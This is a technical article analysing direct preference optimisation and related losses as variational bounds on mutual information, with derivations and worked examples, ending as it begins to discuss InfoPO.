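# Information-theoretic readings of preference-optimisation objectives for language models

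## Preference pairs, the direct preference loss and mutual information

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on human judgements that one response is better than another. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a separate model of what people like, then trains the language model to score well on it. DPO uses a single loss function and requires no sampling from the model during training. Several groups have since argued that this loss, or a close relative of it, is also a bound on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Checking such an argument requires knowing where the DPO loss comes from and how mutual information is estimated from samples.

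### Preference pairs and the reward behind them

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens (words or pieces of words). The model being trained is called the policy, $\pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\theta$ is its adjustable parameters. Its training data are triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$ of a prompt, the response a labeller chose and the response the labeller rejected. The subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing", though *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses "chosen" and "rejected". In the original method, both responses come from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning on good answers. Comparisons are popular because they are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

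A list of choices is not yet something a model can maximise. Both RLHF and DPO therefore assume that a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ lies behind the choices, and the usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal rewards, the labeller picks each half the time. A reward gap of 1 raises the better response's chance of being picked to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, a limitation that DPO depends on.

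RLHF fits $r$ to the comparisons by maximum likelihood and then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the initial policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\mathbb{E}_{p}[\log (p/q)]$, measures how far a distribution $p$ is from a distribution $q$. It is never negative, is zero only when the two are identical, and generally changes when $p$ and $q$ are swapped. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues explain that without this penalty the policy could drift to responses unlike those on which the reward model is accurate, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

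### From the reward problem to the DPO loss

The maximisation above has an exact solution. Fix a prompt and divide the objective by $-\beta$, which turns it into the minimisation of $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-r/\beta]$. The two terms merge into the logarithm of $\pi$ over $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. That denominator is positive but does not sum to one over all responses, so divide it by its sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. What remains to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_r)-\log Z(x)$, where

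$$\pi_r(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is smallest when its two arguments are equal, the best policy is $\pi_r$, which reweights each response's probability under the reference model by the exponential of its reward. However, $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, which are too many to enumerate, and even estimating it takes a lot of computation.

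DPO avoids the sum by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, because it depends only on the prompt, and it cancels in the difference of rewards. Now put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi_r$ and take the negative log-likelihood of the observed choices:

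$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

The implicit reward of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x))$. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. DPO is logistic regression in which the margin predicts which response was chosen.

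Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference model gives each probability 0.5, the true rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta=1$. Then $Z=(e+1)/2\approx 1.859$, and the optimal policy gives the responses probabilities 0.731 and 0.269. Their implicit rewards are $\log(0.731/0.5)=0.380$ and $\log(0.269/0.5)=-0.620$. Each is below the true reward by $\log Z=0.620$, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving the correct difference of 1.

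Leaving the reward's absolute level undetermined loses little. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability, each family of rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt contains exactly one member of the implicit-reward form. They also show that each gradient step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ that is largest when the rejected response has the higher implicit reward. In their experiments, a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

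In the derivation, the responses in the dataset are samples from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. In practice, people like to reuse public preference datasets, and the model that wrote those responses may not be available. Rafailov and colleagues then build a substitute reference by fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses. The distribution in the denominator of the implicit reward therefore need not be the one that generated either the chosen or the rejected responses, which matters for the information-theoretic readings.

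### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable, $H(V)=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, measures how uncertain its value is. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; with logarithms to base 2 it is the bit, and one bit is 0.693 nats. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. The conditional entropy $H(V|U)$ is the uncertainty about $V$ that remains, on average, for someone who knows $U$. Mutual information is the difference:

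$$I(U;V)=H(V)-H(V|U)=\mathbb{E}_{p(u,v)}\left[\log\frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(u,v)\,\|\,p(u)\,p(v)\big).$$

The last form is the most useful here. The joint distribution $p(u,v)$ describes the pairs as they occur, and the product of the marginals $p(u)p(v)$ describes the pairs we would get by randomly shuffling one column of the data. Mutual information is the KL divergence from the real pairs to the shuffled ones. For a single pair of values, $\log\frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)p(v)}$ is the pointwise mutual information, which can be negative even though its average cannot.

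Suppose labellers see two responses in random order and prefer the longer one 75% of the time. Let $L$ record which response is longer and let $B$ record which one the labeller prefers. The joint probabilities are:

| | First preferred | Second preferred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First is longer | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Second is longer | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If length and preference were independent, each inner cell would hold 0.25. The cells in which the labeller prefers the longer response have a density ratio of 0.375/0.25 = 1.5 and a pointwise mutual information of $\log 1.5=0.405$. In the other two cells the ratio is 0.5 and the pointwise value is $-0.693$. Their average, the mutual information, is $0.75\times0.405-0.25\times0.693=0.131$ nats, or 0.19 bits. This equals the drop in the entropy of the preference from 0.693 nats to 0.562 nats once the lengths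 are known. Length therefore accounts for less than a fifth of the uncertainty in the preference, even though the labeller prefers the longer response in three pairs out of four.

Most of the claims about preference training concern conditional mutual information, $I(U;V|X)$, which is the mutual information between $U$ and $V$ among cases with the same prompt $x$, averaged over prompts. The two members of a shuffled pair must then also share a prompt, so the pair comes from $p(u|x)\,p(v|x)$.

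### Why people estimate it with bounds

Mutual information can be computed by counting in a table of four cells, but not for text, because almost no response of appreciable length occurs twice and the data contain samples but no densities. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, describe the standard solution, which is to train a function $f(u,v)$, called the critic, to approximate the density ratio. The formula is arranged so that a poor approximation can only make the result too small, which makes the result a variational lower bound. Better critics give tighter bounds, so maximising the bound over critics is a sensible way to approach the true value from below.

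The argument starts from the fact that KL divergence cannot be negative. For any conditional distribution $q(u|v)$ that someone proposes in place of the unknown $p(u|v)$, it follows that $I(U;V)\ge\mathbb{E}_{p(u,v)}[\log (q(u|v)/p(u))]$. David Barber and Felix Agakov used this inequality in 2003. Poole and colleagues then choose a particular form for the proposal:

$$q(u|v)=\frac{p(u)\,e^{f(u,v)}}{Z(v)},\qquad Z(v)=\mathbb{E}_{p(u)}\big[e^{f(u,v)}\big].$$

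This has the same form as the optimal policy in the DPO derivation, with the critic in place of $r/\beta$ and the marginal $p(u)$ in place of the reference model. The similarity partly explains why people keep finding information theory in preference losses. The match is not exact, because $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ depends on the prompt and a marginal over responses does not.

Inserting this proposal gives the bound $\mathbb{E}_{p(u,v)}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{p(v)}[\log Z(v)]$. The difficult term is again the logarithm of a normalising sum, $\log Z(v)$, and the familiar estimators differ mainly in how they handle it.

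### Four objectives in one notation

$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{joint}}$ denotes an average over real pairs, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{prod}}$ denotes an average over shuffled ones. We maximise each objective below over the critic $f$.

**Donsker–Varadhan (DV).** Monroe Donsker and S. R. Srinivasa Varadhan found this form in their work on Markov processes:

$$I_{\mathrm{DV}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{joint}}[f]-\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{prod}}\big[e^{f}\big].$$

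This bound follows from the previous one because the mean of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the mean. With exact expectations, its value never exceeds the mutual information, and the two are equal when $f$ is the log density ratio, up to an additive constant. With finite samples, the logarithm of a batch mean is lower on average than the logarithm of the true mean, which pushes the estimate up. Poole and colleagues point out that the resulting estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Belghazi and colleagues, who applied the formula to neural networks in 2018 under the name MINE, evaluate it using batch means.

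**Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan (NWJ).** XuanLong Nguyen, Martin Wainwright and Michael Jordan published this one in 2010, in a paper on estimating divergences and likelihood ratios:

$$I_{\mathrm{NWJ}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{joint}}[f]-e^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{prod}}\big[e^{f}\big].$$

The NWJ bound replaces $\log z$ with its upper bound $z/e$, so for any given critic it is no tighter than DV. It doesn't take the logarithm of an average, so its sample estimate is unbiased. The best critic is $1+\log\frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)p(v)}$, with no free additive constant. *Gradient-based Bayesian Experimental Design for Implicit Models using Mutual Information Lower Bounds* (2021) lists two other names for this bound, f-GAN KL and MINE-f.

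The weakness of NWJ is its high variance, since a few shuffled pairs with a high $e^f$ can dominate the average. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) shows that even with the best critic, an estimate from $N$ samples has a variance of at least $(e^{I}-1)/N$. With 64 samples and a true value of 2 nats, the minimum variance is 0.10, which is tolerable. At 10 nats it is 344, which means a standard deviation of more than 18 nats, nearly twice the true value.

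**Jensen–Shannon (JS).** This objective is ordinary logistic classification of real pairs against shuffled ones:

$$J_{\mathrm{JS}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{joint}}\big[\log(1+e^{-f})\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{prod}}\big[\log(1+e^{f})\big].$$

Nowozin and colleagues used $J_{\mathrm{JS}}$ in 2016 to train image generators, and Hjelm and colleagues later proposed it for learning representations. At its maximum, $f$ is the log density ratio, but the value of the objective is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL that cannot exceed $\log 2$) minus $\log 4$, not the mutual information. Poole and colleagues obtain a lower bound on the mutual information by training the critic on $J_{\mathrm{JS}}$ and then inserting $1+f$ into the NWJ formula. They find that this training yields density ratios as accurate as those from NWJ, with lower variance, while training directly on NWJ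 can be unstable because of its exponential. *Connecting Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2025) derives a lower bound on KL divergence as a function of Jensen–Shannon divergence, so raising the JS divergence also raises a lower bound on the mutual information.

**InfoNCE.** van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, turned the problem into a multiple-choice test. Take a real pair $(u_1,v)$, draw $K-1$ further values $u_2,\dots,u_K$ from the marginal $p(u)$, and train the critic to pick out the one that belongs with $v$:

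$$I_{\mathrm{NCE}}=\log K+\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{f(u_1,v)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(u_j,v)}}\right].$$

The expectation is the negative of the usual classification loss, $\mathcal{L}_K$, so the bound is $I(U;V)\ge\log K-\mathcal{L}_K$. Van den Oord and colleagues derived it using an approximation. Poole and colleagues proved it without the approximation by letting the NWJ critic depend on all $K$ candidates and averaging over the position of the true one.

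Any term in the critic that depends only on $v$ cancels between the numerator and denominator, just as $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels in DPO. The trained critic therefore recovers the log density ratio only up to an unknown function of $v$.

The variance is low, because the quantity inside the expectation can never exceed zero and the bound can never exceed $\log K$, but the estimate is biased. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, stress that the bound stays below a positive mutual information for every finite $K$, even when $\log K$ is much larger, and conclude that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator. In the length table, InfoNCE with two candidates and the best possible critic gives 0.065 nats, exactly half of the true 0.131, although the ceiling is far higher, at $\log 2=0.693$.

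Poole and colleagues measured these trade-offs on pairs of 20-dimensional Gaussian variables, for which a formula gives the exact mutual information. They tuned the critic's architecture, the learning rate and the batch size (up to 512) separately for each method. The best estimates were:

| True value (nats) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 1.9 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
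| NWJ | 1.6 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| JS critic, NWJ value | 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 8.1 |

InfoNCE is the most accurate of the three at low values, but it flattens out because it cannot exceed $\log 512$, or about 6.2 nats. NWJ and the JS variant keep rising but fall well short at the highest values. NWJ with a perfect critic would have no bias, so much of their error here comes from imperfect critics. When the experimenters made the problem harder by mixing one variable linearly and cubing it, the estimates at a true value of 10 dropped to 4.8 for InfoNCE, 6.9 for NWJ and 7.6 for the JS variant. None of the methods that Poole and colleagues examined had both low bias and low variance when the mutual information was large and the batch small. A preference pair is a batch of two, but it carries at most one bit, or 0.693 nats, so the difficulties at 8 or 10 nats arise only for readings that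 concern prompts and whole responses.

### Two conditions on the inequality

A preference loss bounds a mutual information only if the positives come from the joint distribution and the negatives from the product of the marginals. Poole and colleagues obtain InfoNCE only when they set the distribution of the extra candidates equal to $p(u)$. If the negatives come from another distribution, the critic learns a different density ratio and the loss bounds a different divergence.

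That divergence can be large when the mutual information is zero. Suppose that 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones are polite, whatever the prompt, and that we record only politeness. The prompt and the chosen response then share no information, yet a critic that treats the chosen response as the positive and the rejected one as the negative reaches $\log 2-\mathcal{L}_2=0.32$ nats. This value reflects the difference between chosen and rejected responses, and it is not a lower bound on the mutual information between prompt and response.

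The other condition is that the bound, $I\ge\log K-\mathcal{L}_K$, must include the constant $\log K$. A critic that guesses at random among $K$ candidates has a loss of $\log K$, which makes the bound zero. Without the constant, the inequality becomes $I\ge-\mathcal{L}_K$, which holds for any nonnegative loss because mutual information is also nonnegative. Omitting the constant does not affect training, since its gradient is zero, but it is needed to calculate an amount of information from the loss. For pairs, the constant is $\log 2$.

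### Which variables, and whether training can change them

A preference dataset contains two binary variables that are easy to confuse. When a labeller sees two responses in random order, the preference label $B$ indicates whether the first one won. The natural quantity for $B$ is $I(B;Y_1,Y_2|X)$, the information that both responses together carry about the outcome, and the DPO loss yields a lower bound on it. The chosen flag $C$ instead describes a single response taken out of its pair, and indicates whether it was the chosen one. *InfoPO* (2025) defines the information in DPO as $I(Y;C|X)$, where $Y$ is a single response, and *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) adopts the same definition.

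The two quantities can differ greatly. Suppose that the possible responses to a prompt form a continuous ranking, that both members of a pair are drawn independently from it, and that the labeller always picks the better one. The two responses together determine the label, so they carry the full 0.693 nats about $B$. A single response usually leaves the outcome uncertain because it could have been paired with a better or worse one. For example, a response at the 60th percentile wins 60% of its comparisons. Averaged over all percentiles, a single response carries only 0.193 nats about $C$.

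The phrase "maximising mutual information" is also ambiguous. When $U$ and $V$ are columns of a fixed dataset, the process that produced the data determines their mutual information, and training a critic only raises the bound towards that constant. Van den Oord and colleagues trained an encoder along with the critic. The encoder is a neural network that turns raw audio, images or text into a compact representation. Training it changes the variables themselves, so the representations can come to share more information, up to the amount that the raw signals share. On recorded speech, a linear classifier using the learned representations identified 64.6% of speech sounds correctly, against 39.7% with standard hand-designed audio features.

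When DPO trains on a stored dataset, the mutual information in the data is fixed, because the prompts, responses and choices are all collected before training begins. The policy enters the loss only through the implicit reward, which takes the place of the critic. By contrast, each update can raise or lower the mutual information between prompts and the policy's own responses, because the policy generates those responses.

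## What the DPO loss bounds: the information in a preference label

The DPO loss gives a lower bound on how much information two responses give about which of them the labeller preferred. The bound holds even if the Bradley–Terry model is false.

### From the loss to the label

A stored preference pair lists the chosen response first, so the winner's position is already known. To make it random, we can toss a fair coin for each pair and swap the two responses if it lands tails. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the responses in the resulting order, and let the preference label $B$ be 1 if $y_1$ is the chosen one and 0 otherwise. For every prompt, $B$ is 1 with probability 1/2, so $H(B|X)=\log 2$. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) similarly enters each pair in both orders, with opposite labels, to test whether a reward model's predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies.

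The swap leaves the DPO loss unchanged. Let $\Delta$ be the implicit reward of $y_1$ minus that of $y_2$. The policy then predicts the label with probabilities

$$q_\theta(B=1|x,y_1,y_2)=\sigma(\Delta),\qquad q_\theta(B=0|x,y_1,y_2)=1-\sigma(\Delta)=\sigma(-\Delta).$$

The margin is $\Delta$ when $B=1$ and $-\Delta$ when $B=0$, so $q_\theta$ assigns the actual label probability $\sigma(\text{margin})$. The DPO loss is therefore the cross-entropy of the label, $-\mathbb{E}[\log q_\theta(B|X,Y_1,Y_2)]$.

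Now let $p(B|x,y_1,y_2)$ be the true probability of each label, which nobody knows. Adding and subtracting its logarithm splits the loss into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=H(B|Y_1,Y_2,X)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\theta)\big].$$

The first part is the uncertainty that remains about the label for someone who has read both responses and knows the true probabilities. The second is the cost of using the policy's probabilities instead. Subtracting both sides from $\log 2$ gives

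$$\log 2-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=I(B;Y_1,Y_2|X)-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\theta)\big]\;\le\; I(B;Y_1,Y_2|X).$$

This is a case of Barber and Agakov's variational bound from *The IM Algorithm*, which calls $q$ the decoder. In one of its examples, which is close to the preference problem, several mobile phone users each send one bit to a base station over a shared noisy channel, and the station decodes each bit by applying a logistic function to a score computed from the received signal. If the label replaces the bit, the two responses replace the signal and $\Delta$ replaces the score, the decoder is DPO's predictor. Mutual information is symmetric, so it doesn't matter that a phone's bit comes before the signal while a label comes after the responses.

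In the standard setup, the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero, the loss is exactly $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, and the bound is zero. A later loss of 0.60 would raise the bound to 0.093 nats, or 0.134 bits.

That conversion needs the loss on held-out pairs, because the expectation is over the distribution that produced the data. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) stresses this point for similar estimates. If labellers tossed coins instead of reading the responses, a large enough policy could memorise the labels and bring its training loss close to zero, which would look like a full bit of information when there is none. Its loss on held-out pairs would be above $\log 2$.

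### Margins that are too large

Suppose that one response in each pair is better and that the labeller picks it with probability 0.75. The true information is then 0.131 nats (0.189 bits), as in the earlier length table. Let the policy give the better response an implicit reward higher by $d$ in every pair. The loss is $0.75\log(1+e^{-d})+0.25\log(1+e^{d})$, which gives these values:

| Gap $d$ | Predicted chance that the better response wins | DPO loss (nats) | Bound (nats) |
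|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.599 | 0.094 |
| $\log 3\approx 1.10$ | 0.75 | 0.562 | 0.131 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.627 | 0.066 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.799 | −0.105 |

The bound equals the true information at $d=\log 3$, where the policy's probabilities are correct. It loosens as $d$ increases further, and is negative above about 2.44. A negative bound is valid but useless, because information is never negative. Barber and Agakov also obtained some negative bounds and left them out of a plot as poor results.

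In every row but the first, the policy ranks the better response higher and so predicts 75% of the labels correctly. Accuracy depends only on the sign of $\Delta$, but the bound also depends on its size. The policy can easily overshoot a gap of $\log 3$. With $\beta=0.1$, reaching that gap multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by $3^{10}$, or 59,049, relative to the reference model, but over 200 tokens this takes an average change of less than 6% per token.

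Experiments with reward models, which usually minimise the same logistic loss, also show that accuracy can stay high when labels carry much less information. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four public preference datasets and trained models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on them. The models reached between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. If the original labels had been perfectly predictable, the flips would have cut the information in each label from 1 bit to 0.12 bits. The models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 as the noise increased. This is correct, because with 30% noise the reward gap that minimises the loss is at most $\log(7/3)$, or 0.85.

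Without added noise, the predictions were less well calibrated. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the average difference between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.183 without noise and 0.086 with 30% noise. Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL divergence to differences in probability, implies that an average error of $\delta$ lowers the bound by at least $2\delta^2$ nats, so an error of 0.183 lowers it by at least 0.067 nats.

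Estimating this quantity takes little data, unlike estimating a large mutual information. In the example with $d=\log 3$, the loss on a single pair is 0.288 nats three times out of four and 1.386 otherwise, so its standard deviation is 0.476. The average over a thousand independent held-out pairs then has a standard error of 0.015 nats.

### Preferences that no reward explains

The Bradley–Terry model appears in the proof only through $q_\theta$, and the inequality holds for any $q_\theta$. The bound is therefore valid even if people's choices do not follow the model, but it is loose because the KL term cannot reach zero.

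In an extreme case, the preferences form a cycle. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and labellers always prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. All three pairs are equally common. The pair determines the label, so it carries the full $\log 2$ of information about the label. But DPO assigns an implicit reward to each response separately, so the three differences in reward around the cycle must sum to zero, whatever the policy. Since the logistic loss is convex, it is lowest when all three differences are zero, which leaves the loss at $\log 2$ and the bound at zero.

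The information that a restricted predictor can find is called usable information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* defines it, for a given family of models, as the drop in the best achievable cross-entropy when the models can see the input. If the family is unrestricted, this equals mutual information. The highest value of $\log 2-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ over all policies is a quantity of this type, with predictors of the form $\sigma(\Delta)$. However, it doesn't meet one condition of the formal definition, that for any prediction the family can make, it must also contain a model that makes that prediction for every input. The only constant prediction possible in DPO is 0.5, because swapping the responses turns $\sigma(\Delta)$ into $\sigma(-\Delta)$. But 0.5 is the best constant anyway when the order of the responses is random, so the baseline is still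 $\log 2$.

### One response carries less than two

The proof does not extend to $I(Y;C|X)$, the information that a single response carries about its chosen flag. The chain rule for mutual information relates it to the information in the label:

$$I(B;Y_1,Y_2|X)=I(B;Y_1|X)+I(B;Y_2|Y_1,X).$$

After the coin toss, $y_1$ is a random member of its pair and $B$ records whether $y_1$ was chosen, so the first term on the right is $I(Y;C|X)$. The second term is the information that the other response adds, and it is never negative. The DPO loss gives a lower bound on the sum, but we can't infer the size of the first term from that bound.

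A smaller version of the earlier ranking example, with four responses, shows that the DPO bound can exceed that first term. The responses have a strict order of quality, all six possible pairs are equally likely, and the labeller always picks the better response. Someone who sees both responses knows the label, so the pair carries 1 bit about it. Someone who sees only one response knows the outcome only if that response is the best or the worst. The second-best wins two of its three comparisons and the third-best wins one, so each leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. The average over all four responses is 0.459 bits, so a single response carries 0.541 bits about its chosen flag.

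If the policy's implicit rewards follow the order in equal steps, $\log 2-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ is 0.70 bits for a step of 1, 0.90 for a step of 2, and 0.96 for a step of 3. It approaches 1 bit as the steps grow and is well above 0.541 for every step of 1 or more, so it cannot be a lower bound on $I(Y;C|X)$. The same proof would give such a bound for a loss that classified responses one at a time by comparing each score with a threshold, but DPO always compares two responses.

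### When a pair is an InfoNCE batch of two

The DPO loss has the form of InfoNCE with two candidates and the implicit reward as the critic. Whether InfoNCE theory applies depends on how the rejected response was obtained.

Ryu and colleagues prove a sharp result for the general case. Draw one candidate from a distribution $q_1$ and $K-1$ others independently from $q_0$, and place the first at a random position $z$ among the $K$. Write $p_z$ for the joint distribution of the candidates when the true one is at position $z$. InfoNCE, including its constant $\log K$, can never exceed

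$$D_{K\text{-JS}}(q_1,q_0)=\frac1K\sum_{z=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}\Big(p_z\,\Big\|\,\frac1K\sum_{z'=1}^{K}p_{z'}\Big),$$

and it attains this value exactly when the exponential of the critic is proportional to $q_1/q_0$. They call the quantity a $K$-way Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is also the mutual information between the position and the candidates, and the proof starts from the same inequality as the bound on the preference label.

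The theorem also limits how close InfoNCE can come to $D=\mathrm{KL}(q_1\|q_0)$. In bits, InfoNCE is at most $D-\log_2\big(1+(2^{D}-1)/K\big)$. When $D$ is 2 bits, this limit is 0.68 bits with $K=2$, 1.19 bits with $K=4$ (although $\log_2 4$ is 2), and 1.93 bits with $K=64$.

The theorem covers preference pairs when, given the prompt, the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions. That happens if someone builds a dataset by pairing an answer from a strong model with an answer from a weak one and marks the strong model's answer as chosen without comparing them. The position of the strong answer is then the label $B$. Bayes' rule gives the true probability that $y_1$ is the strong model's answer as

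$$\sigma\left(\log\frac{q_1(y_1|x)}{q_0(y_1|x)}-\log\frac{q_1(y_2|x)}{q_0(y_2|x)}\right),$$

so the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, with $\log(q_1/q_0)$ as the reward. The earlier example of polite responses is of this type, if the two responses in a pair are independent. Its 0.32 nats are the two-way divergence between the chosen and rejected distributions, whose KL divergence is 0.83 nats.

When a labeller compares two responses and picks one, independence usually fails, because whether a response is rejected depends on the other response. In the example with four ranked responses, the chosen response is the best one half the time, the second-best a third of the time and the third-best a sixth of the time. The rejected response has the same distribution with the ranking reversed. Independent draws from these two distributions would sometimes pair a chosen third-best with a rejected second-best,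 which the labeller never does. The two-way divergence of the two distributions is 0.79 bits. Applying the theorem to the compared pairs would wrongly make this a ceiling on $\log 2-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$, which can get arbitrarily close to 1 bit. The bound on the label doesn't assume independence, so it covers both independently drawn and compared pairs.

### At most one bit per pair

$I(B;Y_1,Y_2|X)$ cannot exceed the entropy of the label, which is at most one bit, however long the responses are. The 61,000 training pairs of UltraFeedback therefore contain at most 61,000 bits of preference information, or less than 8 kilobytes. Pairs that come from the same ranking contain less than one bit each on average, even without noise. Four responses form six pairs but have only 24 possible rankings, so the six labels together contain at most $\log_2 24 \approx 4.6$ bits. The text of the responses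 contains far more information, but the bound counts only the information it gives about the labels.

Real labels carry well under the maximum of one bit. Shen and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 73% between annotators who compared responses to general instructions. An agreement rate differs from the 0.75 in the example above, because two annotators who each independently pick the better response 75% of the time agree on only 62.5% of pairs. If two annotators judge independently with the same probabilities, and all pairs are equally hard, 73% agreement means that each picks the better response 84% of the time and the label carries 0.36 bits. If the dataset instead mixes obvious pairs with pairs on which annotators choose at random, the same agreement rate implies an average of 0.46 bits per label. Other mixtures lie in between, so the lowest expected loss any policy could reach on such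 data is between 0.37 and 0.44 nats.

Direct measurements, which give lower bounds on the information, are smaller still. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, fine-tuned T5-base, a small language model, to predict which of two responses was preferred, and computed the usable information from its predictions on held-out data. They found 0.117 bits per label in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which ranks Reddit comments by upvotes, and 0.0247 bits in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored the responses. In the Reddit data, the difference in response length alone provided 0.066 bits.

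These figures depend as much on T5-base as on the data. Zhang and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B, a larger model, with DPO on UltraFeedback, and its implicit reward was higher for the chosen response in 72.35% of test pairs. A prediction that is right 72.35% of the time leaves at most 0.851 bits of uncertainty about the label. UltraFeedback labels must therefore carry at least 0.149 bits each, six times what T5-base extracted.

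### Why training does not add information

The stored data fix the information in the labels, $I(B;Y_1,Y_2|X)$, so DPO can change only the KL term. A falling loss therefore means that the policy predicts the labels better.

Barber and Agakov originally used the variational bound in a procedure that alternates between two steps. One adjusts the decoder, which tightens the bound. The other adjusts the encoder, the process that turns the source into a signal, and can raise the mutual information itself. DPO on a stored dataset performs only the decoder step. A corresponding encoder step would change which responses people compare or how they judge them.

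Selecting preference data by its information content has had modest effects on training. Zhang and colleagues removed training pairs with negative pointwise information. When labels are balanced, these are the pairs where T5-base gives the recorded label a probability below one half. On a set of harmlessness comparisons, this cut the data from 43,000 pairs to 35,000. Training with DPO on the remaining pairs raised the share of test pairs in which the chosen response had the higher implicit reward from 72.7% to 73.5%, while removing the same number of pairs at random lowered it to 71.4%. On UltraFeedback, the same filter removed almost half of the pairs and the share fell from 72.4% to 71.0%. Shen and colleagues instead selected pairs with dissimilar responses, which they call high-information examples. This often helped their 350-million-parameter reward model but made little difference to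 those with a billion parameters or more.

When a training scheme collects new pairs from the current policy as it improves, the information per label changes between rounds, but it doesn't necessarily rise. If the policy learns to avoid bad answers, its responses become more alike in quality, and labels comparing them carry less information. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label carries 0.47 bits when the true rewards differ by 2, 0.16 bits when they differ by 1, and 0.04 bits when they differ by 0.5.

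## InfoPO: DPO read as InfoNCE, and a loss from another estimator

In *InfoPO*, Teng Xiao and colleagues at Amazon claim that DPO maximises the mutual information between a single response and whether it was chosen, estimated with InfoNCE. They then replace InfoNCE with the NWJ bound, which gives a new loss, also called InfoPO. The claim about DPO doesn't hold. The new loss does well in their experiments, but probably for reasons that have little to do with mutual information.

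### From mutual information to the DPO loss

Xiao and colleagues state the InfoNCE bound on this information, $I(Y;C|X)$, as

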